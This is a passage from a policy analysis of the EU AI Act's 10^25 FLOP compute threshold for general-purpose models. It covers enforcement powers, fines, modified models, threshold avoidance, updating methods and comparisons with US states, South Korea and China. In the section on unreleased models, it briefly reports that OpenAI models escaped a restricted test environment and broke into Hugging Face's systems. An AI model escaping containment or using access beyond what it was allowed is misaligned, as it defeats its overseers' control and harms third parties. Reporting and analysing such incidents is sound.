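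The company cannot avoid the classification by promising good safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks that the provider must keep assessing, and the safeguards count towards meeting that duty. The company could better argue that its model is far less advanced than the leading models at the time. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and 1.3 × 10^25 is only slightly above it.

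If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends a draft decision and lets the company see its file and respond. The duties apply in the meantime, so the company can't delay them by arguing. Even after the Commission accepts the arguments, the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially, for example if further training makes the model much more capable than the company forecast.

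The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. If the company had not reported its 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the Commission could designate the model, fine the company for not notifying, and treat the duties as having applied since the model crossed the threshold. For a model below the threshold, the duties start only when the Commission tells the provider of its decision. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* explains that the criteria for such a designation include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data set, the number of users and training compute.

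A provider designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and can ask again six months after a refusal. The European Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### Powers and fines since August 2026

The mildest formal power is a request for information, which does not amount to an accusation that the provider broke the law. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 providers, mainly those not already in informal talks with the office, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen,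 2026). The questions concerned safety and security, copyright, and transparency.

The European Commission can also test a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand as much access as the provider's employees have, including the model's parameters, its source code and the computers that run it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the provider could use the logs to study the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

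Outside experts may run these tests for the Commission, which must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence, but some of the most experienced evaluators have worked with providers, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act contains the European Commission's strongest measures. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any promises the provider offers there binding.

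In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act. If a provider has complied with every duty and its model is still dangerous, the Commission has to rely on Article 93 instead.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of its turnover, while a company with €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. A breach, such as refusing access to a model or giving incorrect information, must be intentional or negligent to be fined.

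Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Investigative steps such as a request for information restart this period, up to a general limit of ten years.

The deterrent effect of such fines depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a company would save €20 million by concealing that it had crossed the threshold, and estimates a 5% chance that the Commission will find out and fine it. The fine would have to be €400 million (€20 million ÷ 0.05) for the expected fine to equal the saving, and 3% of turnover reaches that amount only for companies with a turnover above about €13.3 billion. For smaller companies, better detection or the threat of losing the European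 market would matter more than the maximum fine.

### Models that are not yet on the market

The EU's powers are least certain before a model is released. *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* (Pinsent Masons) notes that the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the incident fell into a "murky area" because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

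Under the guidelines, however, a model's life begins with its main training run, and providers should manage systemic risk from then on. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines also count internal use as placing a model on the market if the provider needs that use to supply a product or service to others. A model that runs part of a company's customer service could count, while one that only helps its researchers might not. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

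The Commission may therefore learn about a model months before it has clear power to act on what the model does. This is a serious weakness for a threshold aimed at the most advanced models, because their developers use them internally first and some important incidents happen during testing.

### Staff and models

The AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people in autumn 2026, according to the same *New York Times* report, up from the 36 that Stan counted in July. Carey counted about 25 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, which would mean 1.6 staff per model. The true ratio is probably lower, because developers have trained many more large models since then.

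Many more models fall under the lighter duties that begin at around 10^23 FLOP. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be. That is five to eight models for each member of the safety unit, although most need little of its attention.

The workload also depends on what the staff have to do. Reading a notification might take a day. If a full evaluation took four people three months, 40 people who did nothing else could complete 40 a year. Time spent on contested classifications, investigations or designations below the threshold would reduce that number. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160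 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Lowering the threshold without hiring more staff would extend the law to more models, but the AI Office would examine a smaller share of them. Outside experts can help with testing, but officials still have to decide what the results mean and defend the decision in court.

### Penalties in California and New York

Two American states have passed laws on advanced AI that carry much smaller penalties. California's Senate Bill 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws focus on the largest developers, which they define by training compute and revenue.

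| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcing body | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| How a penalty comes about | Commission decision, which a court can review | Lawsuit by the attorney general | Lawsuit by the attorney general |

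For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum EU penalty is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. New York's legislature first passed penalties ten times as high as the final ones, but the governor negotiated them down. New York also planned an office in its Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, to oversee developers. Neither state created a recall power like the Commission's.

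California's law has an unusual rule that large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. This partly makes up for the small fines, because the attorney general can enforce a capability threshold that a company wrote for itself, even though the state never set one. However, a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

Federal law could override both states. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and requesting a proposal for a national law to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so developers have to treat the state penalties as enforceable until a court or Congress intervenes.

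### Who answers for a modified model

An authority also needs to know which company to pursue. Many companies take a finished model and train it further, and the result may behave quite differently from the original. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Further training by the original provider remains part of the same model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

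Suppose a company modifies a model with systemic risk using 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Whether it becomes a provider depends on the original:

- If the original took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, one-third is about 3.7 × 10^24. The modification exceeds this, so the company becomes the provider of a new model.
- If the original took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, like Llama 3.1 405B, one-third is about 1.3 × 10^25. The company does not become a provider.
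- If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute one-third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. The modification exceeds this, so the company becomes a provider.

Whether a modification makes someone a provider therefore depends on how much compute another company used to train the original model. If the original was trained with 10^27 FLOP, someone could add 3 × 10^26 FLOP, thirty times the EU's systemic-risk threshold, without becoming a provider. An earlier draft avoided this by setting a fixed limit of one-third of 10^25 FLOP for modifications to any model with systemic risk. At the time, the AI Office assumed that no existing modification reached that limit.

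A fixed limit is easier to apply, because the modifier needs to know only its own compute. The final rule is meant to identify modifiers that contributed a large share of the model, which is a reasonable aim. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. In the Tülu example, a stage of training that shaped the model's answers added almost nothing to the total compute. A modifier could remove a model's safeguards with similarly little compute and stay far below the limit.

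A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its changes and new training data. If it modified a model with high-impact capabilities, it must also notify the Commission. If a modification falls below the limit, the original provider keeps its duties for the model it released, but it may not know about the modification or be able to reverse it. This is the weakest point in the EU's scheme for models with publicly available parameters, because anyone can download and change them.

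### Goodhart's law and avoidance

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. Training compute tracked capability fairly well while developers had no reason to limit it. Once compute triggers legal duties, developers have a reason to find ways to use less of it without losing capability. The more they succeed, the less useful the threshold is for identifying dangerous models.

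Under French labour law, many duties begin when a firm has 50 employees, including setting up a works council. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found a cluster of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Askenazy and colleagues later argued that some of the cluster comes from firms under-reporting their staff, which is a failure of verification rather than a real decision to stay small.

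Nvidia responded more directly to American export limits on AI chips. In October 2022, the US restricted sales to China of chips that had both a high processing speed and a connection speed to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered the A800, a version of its A100 with the same processing speed but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 the government dropped connection speed from the test and added a limit on performance relative to chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much slower at calculation than the leading H100 but had faster memory, which helps when a model is answering questions.

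The French evidence shows that even moderate duties can change behaviour when they all take effect at the same threshold. Researchers can see firms clustering below the French threshold because thousands of firms are near it. With only a few dozen models near a compute threshold, a regulator could not distinguish avoidance from chance. Leading AI developers also have more to lose than French firms by staying small, since they compete on capability and their models are already far above 10^25 FLOP.

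The chip case is a closer comparison because engineers redesigned a product around a published technical limit. But Nvidia had a much stronger incentive, since it could not sell a chip above the limit in China without a licence, whereas a provider above the EU threshold can still sell its model. Smaller developers are the most likely to avoid the EU threshold. If 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, as Heim and Koessler estimated, duties costing a few million more would add a lot to their budget.

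A developer can also end up below a threshold without trying to avoid it. The Chinese company DeepSeek benefited from saving compute regardless of European law. It trained its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the parameter method puts training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. In 2025 a Commission spokesman told Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute".

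### Remedies for avoidance

The simplest remedy is to stop companies from dividing the total artificially. The EU guidelines count all later training by the provider, or on its behalf, towards the same model. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it and adds another 5 × 10^24, it still has one model, with a total of 1.4 × 10^25. The one-third rule leaves a gap, though. If an independent company adds 2 × 10^24 to the released model, the total passes 10^25, but the addition is less than one-third of the original compute and was not made on the original provider's behalf.

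A general anti-avoidance clause could stop two companies from dividing a training run between them to stay below a threshold. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, similarly forbids companies to split up their services to escape its numerical thresholds. The clause should not apply to a developer that finds a more efficient training method, because that would punish a real improvement. The regulator would have to show why the companies organised the work as they did, which is difficult without internal documents or a whistleblower.

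Adding another metric makes a threshold harder to avoid if the metrics are hard to reduce together. A developer can cut training compute by generating better data, but it will find it harder to also keep down the model's test scores and number of users, since it wants to increase both. The choice of metrics mattered for the export limits, because Nvidia could reduce the connection speed without losing processing speed, and could later reduce processing speed while improving memory.

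Discretion to designate models goes further because developers can no longer be certain that staying below the threshold will keep them exempt. It also works for a model like DeepSeek's, whose developer may not have been trying to avoid the threshold. But the Commission first has to notice the model and gather evidence about its capabilities, which takes staff. Small developers also cannot calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate their models. Publishing the criteria and explaining each decision would reduce that uncertainty without telling developers exactly how to stay exempt.

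## Keeping a threshold current

In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, "future-proof" meant regularly updated. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) focuses on the other sense, in which a rule keeps working for years without amendment.

A law can be designed to last without amendment or to be updated regularly, and achieving one can defeat the other. Parliament might never need to amend a law that covers every model "capable of causing severe harm to the public", but those words contain no figure for a review to update. A law that sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and requires a review every six months is future-proof in the survey's sense, even though the figure may be out of date within two years.

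Some types of threshold also go out of date faster than others. The number of deaths a country will tolerate doesn't depend on what AI models can do, so a risk threshold could in principle stay the same for decades. But of five statements about how thresholds should change as AI becomes more capable, the experts agreed least with the statement that risk thresholds should not change. Capability thresholds also last fairly well, but evaluators need new tests once most models pass the old ones. Compute thresholds go out of date fastest, because each year developers use more compute and need less of it to reach a given capability.

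### Technology neutrality

The EU's usual way of making laws last is technology neutrality, which means regulating the use and effects of a technology without singling out the technology itself. Ojanen gives the example of emissions trading, which rewards companies for cutting carbon emissions by any method. The EU first applied the principle to telecommunications in a 2002 directive, and Ojanen judges that those rules largely kept up as networks changed. A risk threshold is neutral in this sense, but a compute threshold is not, because it rests on the assumption that developers will keep making models more capable mainly by training them with more compute.

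Neutral wording gives companies less legal certainty, because agencies, standards bodies and courts have to work out what the general terms mean. Neutral rules are also harder to write for AI than for telephone networks, which have an obvious purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and larger models can develop abilities that nobody predicted.

Ojanen analysed nine policy documents, including the final AI Act, and concludes that departing from technological neutrality made the Act more future-proof, especially through its specific rules for general-purpose models. The original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, which did not suit models with thousands of uses. The conclusion is plausible, although it is based on documents and not on how the rules worked in practice. It is also a stronger argument for having a category for general-purpose models than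 for using 10^25 FLOP to identify the most powerful ones. That figure is among the most technology-specific parts of the Act, and it has aged quickly.

### Reasons to raise or lower a compute threshold

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the growth in compute used for the largest training runs at 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, compute increases tenfold in about 18 months and almost a hundredfold in three years. EU lawmakers agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. To keep pace with this growth, the threshold would have to be about 10^27 FLOP in December 2026.

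Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would take only about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. Lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to that figure to keep covering models with that capability, but raise it to 10^27, more than 2,000 times as high, to keep singling out the most advanced models. A figure in between, such as 2 × 10^25, would cover many models far behind the leaders and still miss newer models that reached the 2023 capability with less compute.

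Lawmakers therefore have to decide the threshold's purpose before deciding whether to raise or lower it. Erben and colleagues put this question to the EU and recommend that the threshold follow the most advanced models. A lower threshold would cover many old models unless the law excluded those developed before a certain date. Erben and colleagues would use other rules for capabilities that become cheap to develop, and would lower the threshold only as a last resort.

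This is sensible for a filter meant to find new dangers, but the filter can miss smaller models that acquire a dangerous capability later, so those other rules are essential. The Commission can designate such models, but only one at a time.

Nobody knows exactly how fast algorithms are improving. In 2024 Heim and Koessler described the gains as gradual. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. They consider experiments at the scale of the largest models prohibitively expensive, and ask whether regulators could pay for targeted ablation studies, in which researchers remove one improvement at a time to measure its effect.

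Another reason to raise a threshold, according to Erben and colleagues, is that society adapts. Once software companies have used AI to find and repair flaws in their products, a model that can find those flaws is less dangerous. But defences against biological weapons may take much longer to build than defences against hacking, and a single compute threshold can't be raised for one danger and not the other.

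The other reason for raising the threshold is that regulators can examine only so many models, but that limit has nothing to do with how dangerous the models are. Raising the threshold reduces the regulator's workload by removing companies' duties. The regulator could instead leave the duties in place and examine the most advanced models first. Evaluation results would be a better reason to raise the threshold. If tests consistently find little risk in the models just above it, Erben and colleagues would take that as a sign that the threshold is too low.

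### When compute stops tracking capability

Moving the threshold helps only while training compute still gives some indication of what a model can do. Both reasoning at the time of use and low-compute post-training (further training after the main run) weaken that link.

Erben and colleagues describe how post-training could make compute thresholds useless. Developers would stop training larger base models and keep improving existing ones with techniques that need little compute, so capabilities would rise while total compute hardly changed. A regulator could lower the threshold drastically, but the new threshold would cover a very large number of models and still wouldn't identify the most advanced ones.

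In 2025 the authors saw no sign of this, although they also reported that the correlation between compute and capability had weakened. Both can be true if the largest training runs are still growing while other techniques account for a rising share of the improvement. That trend would still be a reason to check at each review whether compute is the right metric, as well as whether the threshold is set at the right level.

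The link has already become harder to use. When a developer doesn't disclose its training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. It doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because the extra computation they do when answering may have raised their scores. Epoch AI's forecasts also count DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model, because R1 is V3 with further training. A count of large training runs would therefore not have changed when R1 appeared, even though the extra training had turned V3 into a reasoning model.

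### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It thinks another 22 are probably below that level but can't rule them out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the total in late 2026 is almost certainly higher. Many of the estimates are rough. Those based on benchmark scores differ from the true figure by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

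Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate for 25 of the 33 models. Applying different thresholds to those 25 shows how much the choice matters:

| Threshold | Level in FLOP | Models covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The current EU figure | 10^25 | 25 |
| The figure Erben and colleagues recommend | 10^26 | 2 |
| One-tenth of the largest training run | 4.6 × 10^25 | 6 |
| The ten largest models | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10 |

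Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26. Raising the threshold to that figure would have exempted the other 23, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and two models from the French company Mistral.

Epoch AI's median forecast is that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. (A model is notable if, for example, it is highly cited, widely used or the best of its kind.) Erben and colleagues want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so on this forecast the 10^26 threshold they recommend would cover too many models by the start of 2027, less than two years after they proposed it.

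These forecasts are very uncertain. Epoch AI's figure for the start of 2027 ranges from about 10 models if investment levels off to about 80 if it booms. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues forecast the number above 10^25 for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their uncertainty ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models. A regulator couldn't use a range that wide to decide how many people to hire. But in all the forecasts, a fixed threshold covers more models every year, so raising it once can only postpone the problem.

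### The EU debate

The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to advise on the rules for general-purpose models. The study by Erben and colleagues was one result.

The study recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, on the grounds that the existing one would capture older models that probably posed no systemic risk. It also suggested two reviews a year to check how many models the threshold covered, how much recent models had improved and how much more efficient algorithms had become. The recommendations were the authors' own and did not bind the Commission.

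*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, urged the Commission to raise the threshold to the same figure, 10^26, ideally before the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. It also proposed letting companies use capability tests as an alternative to compute, calling them more future-proof. Yet it acknowledged that models quickly reach top scores on benchmarks and that new benchmarks keep replacing old ones. Regulators would therefore have to update the tests instead of the compute figure.

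In July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the issue separate from a wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

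Governments, companies and scientists all favoured a revision, but for different reasons. Erben and colleagues wanted regulators to concentrate on the most advanced models. France and Germany had an economic aim, which sets no limit on how far to raise the threshold. If sparing local companies is a reason to prefer 10^26 to 10^25, it will also be a reason to prefer 10^27 once those companies have trained larger models.

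The Commission has been slow to update the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. This is awkward because raising the threshold would leave more models below it, and the Commission could reach those models only by applying the criteria. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments.

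The amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 don't appear to have changed the compute threshold. The law firm Steptoe's list of the main amendments includes later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, and wider powers for the AI Office, but no change to the threshold. That doesn't show that lawmakers decided to keep it, because the Commission can change it on its own initiative and had wanted to deal with it separately.

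The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP when the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. If Epoch AI's trend continued, the largest training runs had by then grown more than fiftyfold since lawmakers agreed on the figure. A threshold used as a filter is less dangerous when it is too low than when it is too high, because it still covers the most advanced models. But a low threshold also burdens companies whose models are no longer near the frontier, and it gives a small AI Office more notifications to sort through.

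### Ways of updating a threshold

Lawmakers can leave updates to an official body or build them into the definition of the threshold. The table compares two examples of each.

| Method | Who decides | How fast | What companies can't predict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | Three to six months after the Commission adopts a change | When the Commission will act and what figure it will choose |
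| Annual review under California's SB 53 | A state department recommends, and the legislature decides | Once a year, plus the time needed to pass a bill | Whether the legislature will accept the recommendation |
| A share of the largest known training run | Nobody, once the formula is law | As soon as a larger run becomes known | How much compute competitors will use |
| A fixed number of top models | The regulator, by ranking models | At each new ranking | How their own models will rank |

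A delegated act lets the Commission change certain parts of a law without the full legislative process. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, have three months to object, and either can extend the period to six. If the Commission reviewed the threshold twice a year, as Erben and colleagues suggest, one change might still be open to objection when the next review began.

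A threshold can also change while a developer is in the middle of a training run. Regular review dates make changes less surprising, but they also let companies time their training runs around them. A company about to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP might wait a few weeks if it expected the threshold to rise to 10^26.

To make changes more predictable, Erben and colleagues propose that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, without binding themselves to it. For example, the EU could have announced in December 2023 that it expected to double its threshold every six months. A company planning a model for December 2026 would then have expected a threshold of about 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Regulators could add a minimum period between changes and an emergency procedure for unexpected breakthroughs.

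The paper's executive summary recommends reviews twice a year, while its main text leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. That body would notice a breakthrough sooner and build up knowledge between decisions, but companies might face new duties at short notice. The two proposals are compatible if the body watches developments all year and normally changes the threshold only on fixed dates.

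California's process is slower. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. But the threshold stays at 10^26 operations until the legislature amends it. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the largest training runs would increase almost fivefold between recommendations. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which should keep the number of companies manageable even as more models pass the compute threshold.

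An annual review can recommend a different metric, which a formula cannot do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at the governor's request before SB 53 became law, called for ways to revise or replace metrics as well as update their values. The European Commission has some of this flexibility because it can also amend the Act's benchmarks and indicators.

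Tying the threshold to the largest known training run lets it adjust without waiting for officials to act. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. The number is less predictable in Epoch AI's scenarios, where between 3 and 56 notable models in 2030 could use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, depending on how many companies can afford to compete.

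Such a threshold can also move abruptly. In Epoch AI's list, Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the next largest model, Claude Opus 4, took about 1.5 × 10^26. Without Grok-3, a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would have been 1.5 × 10^25 and covered 18 models. Including Grok-3 raises the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25, which 13 of those 18 models fall below. One training run by xAI would therefore have ended the extra duties for those 13, most of them made by its competitors, even though none had become safer.

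Companies would then have a reason to announce or conceal large runs to move the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest following the average trend among leading models, which would limit any one company's influence. But neither version would account for better algorithms. If a new technique allowed a model to match the leaders with a hundredth of the compute, that model would fall below the threshold.

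Covering a fixed number of top models gives the regulator a predictable workload, but small differences in compute can then determine which models are covered. In Epoch AI's list, the tenth-largest training run took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the eleventh about 3.4 × 10^25, a gap of 6%. The Commission's guidelines allow a 30% error in a provider's estimate, so the regulator couldn't reliably tell which of the two models belonged in the top ten. It would also need figures from every large developer, including those that expected to rank lower.

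The number of top-ranked models to include also needs justifying. Epoch AI's database defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released, whereas an earlier version used the top five. Fixing a model's rank at release prevents later models from changing its status. If the regulator instead repeated the ranking every year, a dangerous model could become exempt from the extra duties while millions of people were still using it.

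A published schedule of increases, combined with regular reviews, seems the best compromise for a threshold meant to follow the most advanced models. Companies could plan several years ahead, the threshold would keep rising even if officials were slow, and a review could halt the increases if they no longer made sense. The schedule would need a legal basis, because a forecast that the Commission can ignore does not raise the threshold by itself.

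### Institutions and wording

How well this works depends partly on the people who run it. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned 29 European experts over two rounds in mid-2024, using a Policy Delphi, a survey method meant to bring out disagreements as well as consensus. The experts broadly agreed that future-proof AI regulation would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on technical details or scope.

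The panel's answers are limited evidence about thresholds. Only 12 people took part in both rounds, and only three of the 41 responses came from industry. The questions were about AI governance in general, and the experts answered before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. People who work on public policy may also be inclined to think that public institutions matter most.

Later events in the EU fit their view, though. The Commission had the legal power to change the threshold, a detailed study recommending a new figure, and support from two of the largest member states, but it did not change it. Clearer wording about the need to keep the threshold current would probably not have made a difference.

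The law's wording still determines how much an institution has to do to keep a threshold current. Without the power to adopt delegated acts, the Commission would have to ask the Parliament and the Council to amend the Act each time the threshold needed changing. A schedule in the law would have raised the threshold automatically, even if a sudden gain in efficiency had made smaller models dangerous. Only a regulator with enough skilled staff to test those models would be likely to notice the danger in time.

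## Harmonising thresholds between countries

The experts in the survey rated harmonisation lowest of the six criteria. Their statement, that thresholds should "as much as possible, be set in similar ways", also left open what should be similar. Countries could agree on any of five things:

- **The level.** California, New York and South Korea all use 10^26 operations.
- **The metric.** The EU and California both use training compute, at levels ten times apart.
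- **The method of measurement.** Laws with the same metric and level can still produce different totals. The EU's Article 51 counts floating-point operations, while California also counts integer operations, so a developer that trained partly in integer arithmetic could report a lower figure in Brussels than in Sacramento.
- **A common minimum.** Each country agrees to be at least as strict as a shared line and may be stricter. If the minimum were a compute threshold no higher than 10^26, the EU's 10^25 would satisfy it.
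- **The consequence.** Countries could require the same tests or reports above the threshold, wherever each of them sets it.

Countries can also keep different rules but accept each other's assessments, which is called mutual recognition. In South Korea, a company whose AI is used in sensitive areas such as healthcare and lending may reuse an impact assessment it prepared under the EU AI Act or an international standard, according to Eichen's summary for the International Association of Privacy Professionals. California and New York may each accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to their own. None of these provisions covers tests of whether a model has crossed a threshold.

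Recognising another jurisdiction's evaluations also works better for the jurisdiction with the higher threshold. A country with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can accept an evaluation that the EU has already required. But if that country doesn't require an evaluation of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the EU has no evaluation to accept.

### Current laws compared

The table draws on the EU Act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The New York bill rewrote the RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Korean compute figure comes from the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the other Korean conditions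 from Eichen.

| Law | Metric and level | Other conditions | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | None, but the provider can contest the classification | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents, protect the model |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Heavier duties if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | All: publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days. Large developers: also publish and follow a safety framework |
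| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California; covers only models developed, deployed or operating in New York, and exempts academic research | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and help pay for supervision |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP (draft decree) | The model must be state of the art and able to have widespread, significant effects on life, safety or basic rights | Manage risks throughout the model's life, respond to incidents, submit records to the ministry |
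| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | No compute threshold | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and registration of the algorithm |

China also has an AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in 2025, which grades risks but is not binding.

Sources disagree about what the final Korean decree contains. In December 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the government would finalise the decree largely as drafted, and Eichen treats the compute threshold as part of the rules now in force. But according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the decree the president signed on 21 January 2026 left out the drafted safety provisions. The practical details were still unsettled in August 2026, when BSA (2026), a software industry association, asked the ministry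 to postpone a notice on how developers should meet the safety duty.

The English version of the ministry's release and Eichen's article also give the Korean figure in operations "per second". This must be a mistake, because the figure would then describe the speed of about 100 billion H100 chips instead of the amount of computation used in training.

### One model under all five

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it in all five places. In the EU, the model is at five times the threshold, so the company must notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the EU's 2026 amendments left them unchanged (Constantin, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, 2026).

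In California, New York and South Korea, the same model used only half the training compute that would meet the threshold, so its developer has no duties under these rules, however large the company is. In China, the company's duties depend on the kind of service it offers, not on the model's training compute. Most of the models that Epoch AI counted above 10^25 are also below 10^26.

Now suppose the company adds 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. California and New York count a developer's later training, so the model crosses their thresholds. The company must publish a report on the model and, because its revenue exceeds $500 million, a safety framework. With revenue of $200 million, it would only have to report incidents and publish a basic report. In South Korea, it could still argue that the model is not state of the art.

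The laws would also differ in who receives the information. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California requires developers to disclose information on their websites, while the EU requires them to make similar disclosures directly to regulators.

The EU and South Korea both use a one-third threshold to help decide who becomes responsible for a modified model, but the EU applies it to training compute, while the Korean guidelines apply it to the model's parameters. A company that modifies another company's model could therefore mistakenly assume that the two tests are the same.

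### Arguments for harmonisation

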